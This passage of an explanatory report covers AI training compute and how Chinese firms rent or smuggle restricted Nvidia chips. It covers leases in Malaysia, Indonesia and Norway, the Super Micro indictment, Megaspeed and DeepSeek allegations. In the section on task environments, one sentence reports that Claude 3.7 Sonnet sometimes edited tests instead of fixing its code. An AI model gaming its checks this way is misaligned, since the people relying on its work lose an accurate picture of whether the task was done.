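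In June 2025 another Chinese developer, MiniMax, reported that RL for its M1 model had taken 512 H800s three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours.

By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending a larger share on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. That budget includes fine-tuning as well as RL, and the paper does not specify which pre-training run it refers to. If that run cost about as much as DeepSeek-V3's, 10% would be about 280,000 H800 hours. DeepSeek also argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

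RL's share of training compute may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to calculate the best share of a compute budget to spend on RL. That share grew as the budget grew. The calculations stop at 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than a leading model takes, so they are weak evidence about the best share for a leading model.

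### What 300 servers could do in 60 days

For the 300 servers in Huang and Lin's account, a calculation has to assume the type of chip and the length of the lease. With eight H100s per server, 60 days of continuous use and 35% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run really achieves), the total is

2,400 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.35 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

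By the standard approximation, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴. The lease would therefore cover that run with some compute to spare. DeepSeek's own cluster was a similar size, and used 2,048 H800s for 55 days, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). When V3 came out in December 2024, it was the strongest open model among those compared in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

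The utilisation figure is reasonable, since DeepSeek-V3's FLOP and chip-hours imply about 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, so a team working only at 16 bits would need to be more efficient to reach the same figure. A 30-day lease would halve the total, and 20% utilisation would reduce it to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using B200s instead of H100s would more than double the total. At $2 per chip-hour, the 60 days would cost about $6.9 million. The calculation shows what a cluster of this size could do, not what the company trained.

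The same lease would provide 3.46 million chip-hours, more than 23 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for R1's RL. If the work divided perfectly among 2,400 chips, R1's RL would take about two and a half days. DeepSeek-V3.2's, at a rough minimum of 280,000 chip-hours, would take about five days. In practice both would take longer, because extra chips cannot speed up the longest answers much. A team that wanted only an R1-sized run could instead rent 64 servers for about 12 days.

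A team that spent all 60 days on RL for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would probably run out of good tasks long before the lease ended. If 80% of the chips generated 1,000 tokens per second each, they would produce about 10 trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 10,000 tokens, though the actual speed depends heavily on the software and the length of the answers. The other 480 chips, at 35% utilisation, could train on about 4 trillion of those tokens. With 16 answers per task, a billion answers would go through DeepSeek-V3.2's 85,000 prompts more than 700 times, whereas Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice.

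### What rented chips cannot supply

Good tasks need good environments, which are hard to build. For a programming task, an environment contains the code, the tools the model can use and the tests that score its work. If the tests are weak, the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Patel and AJ write that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

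Environments also need their own computers. Most run on ordinary processors, and a lease of AI chips may not include enough of them. Cursor gave each task its own virtual machine. Each of its clusters could start more than 500 of these per second and manage hundreds of thousands. Fireworks AI's *what deepseek v4 says about training platforms* describes a similar system that DeepSeek built for V4, with logs detailed enough to resume an interrupted answer at the token where it stopped. A team could keep the environments in China and connect to them over the internet, but every command the model issued would then have to travel there and back, so the model would spend more of each rollout waiting.

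The engineers also have to be skilled. Jaghouar and colleagues found that smaller models trained stably, but both 32-billion-parameter models they tried grew unstable and eventually collapsed in preliminary tests. They kept the main run stable by limiting the size of the updates and switching off a standard tool for speeding up code. Testing smaller models at home would not catch instability that appears only at full size. Some settings can only be found by trial and error. The Allen Institute for AI ran each stage after pre-training several times for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025). To choose one setting for supervised fine-tuning, it tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which used about 37,000 chip-hours before RL began.

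RL also depends on a strong starting model, because a model that never solves a task gets no useful signal from it. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of math problems, its rewards barely rose. They rose clearly once the team kept only the problems the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. Cursor tested the effect of the starting point directly by giving a smaller model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then a short round of fine-tuning and the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards.

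Researchers disagree about how much RL can add to what the starting model knows. Several studies have found that it mainly makes a model more likely to give a correct answer that it could already find in several tries. If so, the model's success rate on a single try should rise while its best result over many tries stays about the same. In Cursor's run both improved, which suggests that RL can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

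The gains also vary with how much RL the starting model has already had. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that had already had extensive RL. Further RL raised its score on the 2024 mathematics competition only from 76.6 to 78.8, and its instruction-following score fell slightly. Composer 2 improved much more on Cursor's own programming test, scoring 61.3 compared with Kimi K2.5's 36.0, although some of that gain came from the extra pre-training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, it scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5.

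## How Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company that trains a model on rented Nvidia chips usually has no contract with Nvidia, which may never have heard of it. It rents the chips from an operator in the country where they are located. The operator bought its servers from a server builder, which bought the chips from Nvidia. The operator often rents its building too, and the Chinese company may rent the chips through a subsidiary, so one rental can involve six companies.

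### Who does what, and what they know

A server builder combines Nvidia's chips with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and sells the finished servers to a cloud operator. The operator owns the servers throughout the lease and keeps them running. A data-centre company supplies the building and electricity, unless the operator has its own building. A tenant signs the lease and pays the rent. The engineers who log in may work for the tenant or for its parent company in China.

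| Company | What it usually knows about the user |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which operator it approved; the user only if someone in the chain names it |
| Server builder | Which operator is buying; sometimes the user as well |
| Cloud operator | Who signs and pays; often the parent company too |
| Building owner | Which operator rents the space, and how much electricity it draws |
| Tenant | Everything, if it belongs to the same group as the user |

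Most of the money goes into the servers. In one Indonesian deal, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips cost about $3.1 million, or $65,000 a month if the owner spreads the cost over four years. Data-centre space costs much less. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report on the contract records of a Singapore cloud company that Washington has since blacklisted, lists a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts (MW) of a Malaysian data centre at $897 million, or about $111 per kilowatt per month. Such a rack needs about 130 kilowatts, which would cost about $14,000 a month at that price.

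Expensive servers lose money quickly when idle, so operators like to find customers before they buy. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, told Huang and Lin about putting $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi recalled being told to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

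Customers can also finance the hardware themselves. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid several companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). A customer that pays this much in advance carries much of an owner's risk, although the operator still legally owns the machines.

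Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through their own foreign subsidiaries instead of renting them from an operator. In mid-2026, the US government moved to stop shipments of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese firms outside China. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the government's guidance suggested the best chips might have been reaching those firms' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. A subsidiary that buys servers can use them for as long as they work.

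### INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chipmaker to the user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen who heads the AI institute at Fudan University.

Nvidia first sold the chips in California to Aivres, a server builder. Aivres then sold 32 racks, each holding 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Journal's sources said that Aivres also found the customer, INF Tech, and that Indosat bought the racks only after it had INF Tech's contract. Representatives of Fudan University took part in the talks, but INF Tech signed the contract. By October 2025 the servers were at Indosat's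 site in Jakarta.

The servers went to Indonesia, where INF Tech used them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached China* mistakenly says they landed on "Chinese shores".

2,304 Blackwell chips could do about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days at 35% utilisation, the same assumptions used earlier for the 300 servers in Malaysia. That is nearly three times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and a large amount for a start-up.

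Aivres is the most contentious company in the chain. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of its parent company. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2023 over alleged work for the Chinese military. Nvidia may not sell to Inspur, but the listing did not cover Aivres, a US company. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) reports that a later New York Times investigation found Aivres was Inspur's own California business under a new name, with the same offices and staff. Federal officials have begun looking into it. IANS also reports that Aivres' shipments to Southeast Asia went on to China, but the summary in OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) says only that Chinese firms gained access to the technology.

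According to Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal as long as the Chinese customer did not use the chips to help with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls.

### ByteDance's clusters in Malaysia and Norway

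ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, rents on a much larger scale. In March 2026 the Journal reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud on about 500 Blackwell racks, or 36,000 chips, in Malaysia. Under the same assumptions, sixty days on that cluster would give roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 34 times as much as the 300 servers.

Aolani would own and operate the racks and Aivres would supply them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and Nvidia had made it a top-tier cloud partner with priority access to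 new chips.

The new hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. That is $5 million per rack, well above what Indosat paid, perhaps because it includes networking, storage or installation. Aolani was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so someone else had to provide most of the money. Tom's Hardware could not find out who, but initial payments had reportedly gone through.

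ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide. This is plausible, since about a quarter of its revenue comes from abroad and it has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Under this plan, ByteDance could also train models on the cluster and later run them in China. Aolani told Tanna and Christy of Reuters that it aims to serve many companies across Asia and beyond, and it told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them.

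In October 2026, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 MW in Malaysia, which would raise its capacity there from about 80 MW committed in 2026 to as much as 580 MW by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Five hundred Blackwell racks need about 65 MW, plus cooling, so the 80 MW is close to what the ByteDance cluster would use. At the same ratio of chips to power, 580 MW would support about 260,000 Blackwell chips. The letters are not binding leases, and Aolani does not expect the new sites to start operating until the second half of 2027, after the new US licensing rule is due to take full effect.

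ByteDance has also discussed renting more than 7,000 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and it already rents more than 2,000 in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company. The Norwegian lease is in the name of Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing to list its shares in the United States did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

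### A lease for 200 servers that changed hands

A Chinese company can also take over a lease meant for another customer. Huang and Lin report that in early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 AI servers that a data centre in Malaysia had set aside for an American cloud company. They do not identify either company, the data centre or the type of chip. If each server held eight chips, the lease would have covered 1,600 chips.

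Anyone who checks the customer only at the time of sale can miss a change like this. A server builder that asked in 2024 who would use those machines could have been told truthfully that an American company would, but a few months later that was no longer true.

### Why nobody was clearly responsible

Until November 2026, US controls applied mainly when hardware crossed a border. Exports of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia or Indonesia did not usually need a licence, so no official had to approve the buyer or the buyer's customers. The companies did the checking themselves, and each could cite a check that it or another company had made.

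In the Jakarta case, Nvidia said that its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received any products. Aivres could buy the chips because it is a US company. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers have to meet the same rules, and that Indosat supports those that do. No one has shown any of this to be false, but none of these checks was meant to decide whether a Shanghai start-up should have access to 2,304 Blackwell chips.

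Aivres introduced the customer and Indosat signed a contract with it, so both companies knew who would use the machines. Neither had to ask a government for permission. Thea Kendler, the former export-control official, said the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let the US government examine customers as well as exporters. Without the rule, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

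Some rentals needed no disguise, but for the March 2025 trip to Malaysia, the data centre and its customer changed the paperwork, switching to a Malaysian tenant in the hope of less scrutiny.

Nvidia later tightened its own vetting, and by July 2026 it had drawn up a private list of approved buyers in Asia that left out more than half of its customers there, according to TNW's *Nvidia builds a white list*, which relays a Financial Times report. TNW objects that Nvidia was keeping the list for a government that would rather not write one itself. A seller also has little incentive to turn away good customers, and a rejected buyer cannot easily find out why it was left off a private list or challenge the decision.

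### How much Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia

In December 2026 the New York Times published an analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, using investment filings, trade records and industry data. The newspaper found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, or 34% (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

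The figure counts a developer with one Chinese customer the same as one that serves only Chinese customers, and the data centres differ in size, so it does not show that Chinese companies use a third of the region's AI chips. The share of developers with Chinese customers may also be higher than a third, because tenants with Singaporean or Malaysian names can be hard to trace to China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero goes further in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), writing that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

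Much of the money behind these data centres is American, and the investments and projects described here were all legal. By the end of September 2026, banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centres in the region. For example, the private-equity firm Bain Capital helped set up Bridge Data Centres in 2017. Bridge opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion in 2025 from banks including JPMorgan and Citigroup.

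Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data cited by Huang and Lin. Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025. But a billing address is weak evidence of where the chips went, and neither figure separates Chinese demand from other demand.

In mid-2025 the property company Jones Lang LaSalle put the capacity of all data centres in the same four countries at nearly 2,000 MW, about as much as London and Frankfurt together. Aolani's planned 580 MW would be more than a quarter of that.

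There seems to be no published estimate of the share of Chinese AI computing that companies rent abroad. Even the total inside China is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, compared with about 15 in the rest of Asia-Pacific, but notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Its figures also cover every kind of data centre, including those that run websites and store files.

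The reported deals for INF Tech and for ByteDance in Malaysia, Indonesia and Norway total about 47,000 Blackwell chips, most of which were only planned when the reports appeared. In 16-bit arithmetic, they would match about 108,000 H200s. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, and the 47,000 excludes Alibaba's rentals, Moonshot's reported use of chips in Thailand and any unreported deals. Renting abroad is therefore a substantial source of computing for China's largest AI companies, but outsiders cannot calculate what percentage it provides.

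### Working on site or over a network

Once a company has a lease, its engineers can work at the data centre or log in from China. Some projects probably do both, with a few people on site to load the data and colleagues at home monitoring the run. The engineers who flew to Malaysia in early March 2025 had returned only "recently" when Huang and Lin published their article in mid-June, so they may have been away for up to three months.

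Travel adds little to the cost. Flights, hotels and meals for four people over three months might come to $100,000, less than one day's rent for 300 servers at $2 per chip-hour. Working remotely saves that money and, more usefully, lets the team reach all its colleagues and original data when something goes wrong.

Distance does not slow training much if all the chips are in one building. Beijing is about 4,400 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 44 milliseconds to get there and back. An engineer typing commands would barely notice the delay, and the chips exchange updates with each other, not with Beijing. Moving the training data can be slow, but a team has to do it only once.

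Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists other drawbacks of renting: queues, shared capacity, limited freedom to customise the system and dependence on someone else's schedule. People in the industry told the Journal that renting Blackwell chips had been expensive and awkward. These problems are worst for small teams that use whatever capacity a general cloud has available. INF Tech and ByteDance avoided some of them by having operators buy clusters for them, which takes a long commitment and a lot of money. The Tom's Hardware article also cites a UBS estimate that China's largest cloud companies made about $57 billion of capital investments in a year, roughly a tenth of what their US peers spent.

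A tenant also gives up physical control of its data, wherever its engineers work. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but the servers normally have to decrypt the data to train on it. Operator staff with full access to the machines could in principle copy the data or the trained weights. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which is meant to keep a server's owner from reading a customer's work, though the customer has to set it up and trust it. Engineers on site can at least bring the data in themselves and see who handles the machines.

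Most operators have little reason to look at what a tenant is doing. They can see how busy the chips are, how much electricity the chips draw and how much data goes in and out. A network provider can see the volume and endpoints of encrypted traffic but not its contents. A team that flies its data in avoids a large, visible transfer, but its engineers have to pass through customs and immigration.

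The operator can also switch the machines off. If a government orders the operator to end a lease during a training run, the tenant keeps only the data and checkpoints it has already copied elsewhere.

### Whether renting should be allowed

Nvidia has publicly defended the trade. A representative told Huang and Lin that "ensuring that the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure" promotes US national and economic security. When the ByteDance deal became public, the company argued that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* prints a longer version of the statement, in which Nvidia added that the controls had already handed the Chinese market to foreign competitors and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

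The argument for allowing rentals assumes that customers who cannot rent Nvidia chips will turn to a rival, most likely Huawei. The rival's revenue would grow, its software would improve as more people used it, and US companies would lose sales and jobs. Renting also leaves the United States more leverage than selling does, because a rented chip in Malaysia stays with an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment. The United States could not control a chip once it was in Shanghai.

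Critics answer that the controls were meant to limit how much computing Chinese developers could use, and that a model trained in Johor is as good as one trained in Shanghai. The developer takes the weights home, and no later sanction can undo the training. Tom's Hardware also reports the worry that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to work with the state, whatever the company intended when it signed the lease. Faisal supports this worry by pointing out that Alibaba helped found an AI laboratory with military links, where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks.

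The US government had acted before on a similar fear that Chinese companies could use restricted hardware through a third party without importing any. In 2024 it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia chips and securing a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

If Huawei's chips are as far behind in training as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate, a Chinese developer that lost its rentals could not switch to them and keep training at the same pace. The gap is smaller for running finished models, so Nvidia's case is stronger for clouds that serve customers than for clusters that train new models.

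The effect of a ban on Chinese tenants also depends on whether the chips would otherwise go unsold. The 200 servers in Malaysia had an American customer lined up before the Beijing company took over the lease. If demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, as it did there, some operators would lose their best customers under a ban, but Nvidia might lose few sales.

Renting weakened the controls for companies with enough money but did not cancel them. Chinese companies still paid intermediaries, waited for capacity and risked losing it, and Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that Chinese executives were complaining that the restrictions stifled their AI development even as ByteDance secured its cluster. The announcement of the US licensing rule for overseas data centres set off a rush to reserve capacity in November 2026. After the announcement,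 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule would limit the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models.

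## How restricted chips and servers are smuggled

A company that gets restricted chips into China can run them in its own data centre for years, without depending on an overseas operator who can switch them off. But bringing them in without a licence breaks US law much more plainly than renting them abroad does, and moving servers takes far more physical work than flying hard drives.

### Why a server is harder to move than a drive

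The 60 drives that went to Malaysia in March 2025 would have weighed about 10 kilograms and cost a few thousand dollars if they were ordinary portable drives. A server with eight Hopper chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 300 servers, holding 2,400 chips, would weigh 39 tonnes. At the price Indosat paid per chip for its Blackwell racks in Jakarta, that many chips would cost about $104 million.

A GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's largest systems, holds 72 Blackwell chips, is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle.

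If customs officers seize a server, the company loses the money it spent on it, whereas a seized drive only causes a delay because the company still has the original data. A server's serial numbers can also connect it to its maker years later. Once running, a server needs a lot of electricity and occasional repairs, and Nvidia says it supports only authorised products.

The law also treats chips and data differently. Blackwell chips have always needed a US licence to go to China, even after a foreign company has bought them. Nobody has pointed to a US rule against a Chinese company flying its own spreadsheets and video clips to Malaysia.

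### The sales chain from Nvidia to the user

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Other users buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or buy through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell directly to users and instead supply resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

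Chips can leave the authorised route at any of these stages. A buyer can lie to the seller about who will receive the servers. A reseller can buy them honestly and then sell them to someone in China. Smugglers can divert a shipment in transit or after it has been stored in a warehouse. An operator can install servers, let inspectors see them and then ship them elsewhere.

Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to a chip after a reseller sells it on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert it. The law defines knowledge fairly broadly, so a seller who sees warning signs must ask questions and cannot escape liability by avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too. The US government can fine them without another country's help, but it normally has to have them arrested and extradited before it can put them on trial.

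Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). His description fits the reseller trade, but it fits the largest current US case less well because one defendant co-founded a company that buys chips from Nvidia and builds them into servers.

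### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked for the company; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

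Prosecutors say the conspirators had already sent the servers to China and passed inspections by displaying non-working replicas. If this is true, inspectors missed the diversion even though they visited the right building and counted the right number of machines.

On 8 December 2026 a court unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, as a defendant. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his companies to hide the real customers. Those customers allegedly included Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and some with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say Shao owns a company that develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US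 indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

In evidence Farrell describes, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao by text message in April 2025 "for bringing big business!" Liaw then allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Blackwell chips. At eight chips per server, the order would include at least 8,000 chips, more than three times as many as the company in the Malaysian case probably rented.

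To convict Liaw, prosecutors will have to prove that he knew the servers were going to China. A shipment to a Singapore company doesn't prove that, and neither does being pleased with a large order. Liaw, a US citizen, is awaiting trial. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, and Shao, a citizen of China, are fugitives. A defendant who has signed a plea agreement could become an important witness. The defendants are all individuals, and Oreskovic notes that the new indictment refers to Super Micro only as a publicly traded US server manufacturer and does not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

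### Megaspeed

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026), and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and its main customer was Alibaba.

If those chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used them, Alibaba was renting them, as INF Tech and ByteDance did with theirs. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. Because Megaspeed may have done both, its total purchases are a poor guide to how many chips it diverted.

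The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), published on 17 November, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to Fortune, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia put the company on the list because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

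Accounts differ on how long Alice Huang ran Megaspeed. Farrell writes that she stepped down as managing director in November 2023, while The Korea Times reports that she led it until 2025. The joint statement calls her the company's chief executive in June 2025. The new indictment could explain the difference, since it alleges that a Megaspeed executive whose career matches hers kept a leadership role after stepping down. Prosecutors have not charged her.

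Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over his affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

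In a written statement, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said that Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December that somebody had diverted some Nvidia chips there. The two statements, which EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) contrasts, are compatible because the second is not specifically about Megaspeed. A week later, the indictment became the first official US accusation linking the company to smuggling. As of 9 December 2026, the criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

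### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

In late November 2026, Bloomberg found loan records listing Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Another, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

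The GB300 rack is the better documented of the two because Shuoyao's papers listed its serial number. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, had made the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it, so how it reached China is unknown.

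The loan is several times the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for a Blackwell rack, so the security may have included other equipment, or the lender may have valued the rack at a much higher Chinese price. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, or 256 chips if each server held eight. H200s are weaker evidence of smuggling than Blackwells because China approved large imports of them in January 2026, but Kezhan's loan came before that.

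The documents are good evidence that Blackwell chips reached the site, but weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties to the company as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and nobody has shown that Megaspeed ever owned the rack.

### The DeepSeek allegation

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through smugglers and was using them to develop its next model. Six unnamed people said that shell companies had set up working data centres in Southeast Asia, waited until contractors for the server builders had inspected them, then dismantled them and sent the servers to China. The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to the much larger 72-chip racks.

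Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. It called the idea "far-fetched" but said it followed up every tip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

A few thousand smuggled chips would be enough to pre-train a model like DeepSeek V3. Under the assumptions used for the Malaysian cluster, 3,000 Blackwell chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

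Part of the story has since become easier to believe. The Super Micro indictment describes people fooling inspectors after the real servers had gone. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Neither the indictment nor Huang's statement is evidence about DeepSeek. DePue found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's models, which are more relevant, but chips rented abroad would leave the same traces, so the claim that DeepSeek smuggled chips is still unproved.

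### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore's police raided 22 sites and arrested nine people in February 2025. Prosecutors charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen, with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Singapore can prosecute such fraud under its own law without enforcing American export controls.

Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that the government did not know whether they had stayed there. The transactions came to about $390 million. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 1,300 servers, or 10,400 chips.

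Singapore opened the case without claiming to know that the chips had reached China, although many news reports treated this as fact. The court adjourned the case several times during 2025 while the police continued to investigate, and it did not go to trial that year.

### How many chips have been smuggled

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the most careful public estimate, but they had to rely on press reports and other partial evidence.

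The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the trade. At Indosat's price per Blackwell chip, $1 billion would buy about 23,000 chips, but it would buy fewer from smugglers, who charge more.

Criminal cases give a third kind of figure. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 58,000 chips at Indosat's price, or more if many of the servers held cheaper Hopper chips. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars in alleged smuggling. Prosecutors charge only the schemes they discover, so actual smuggling could be much larger, but they may also fail to prove some of what they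 allege.

Adding these figures together could count some servers twice. The Financial Times' figure covers three months in the spring and early summer of 2025, and the messages between Liaw and Shao date from April of that year.

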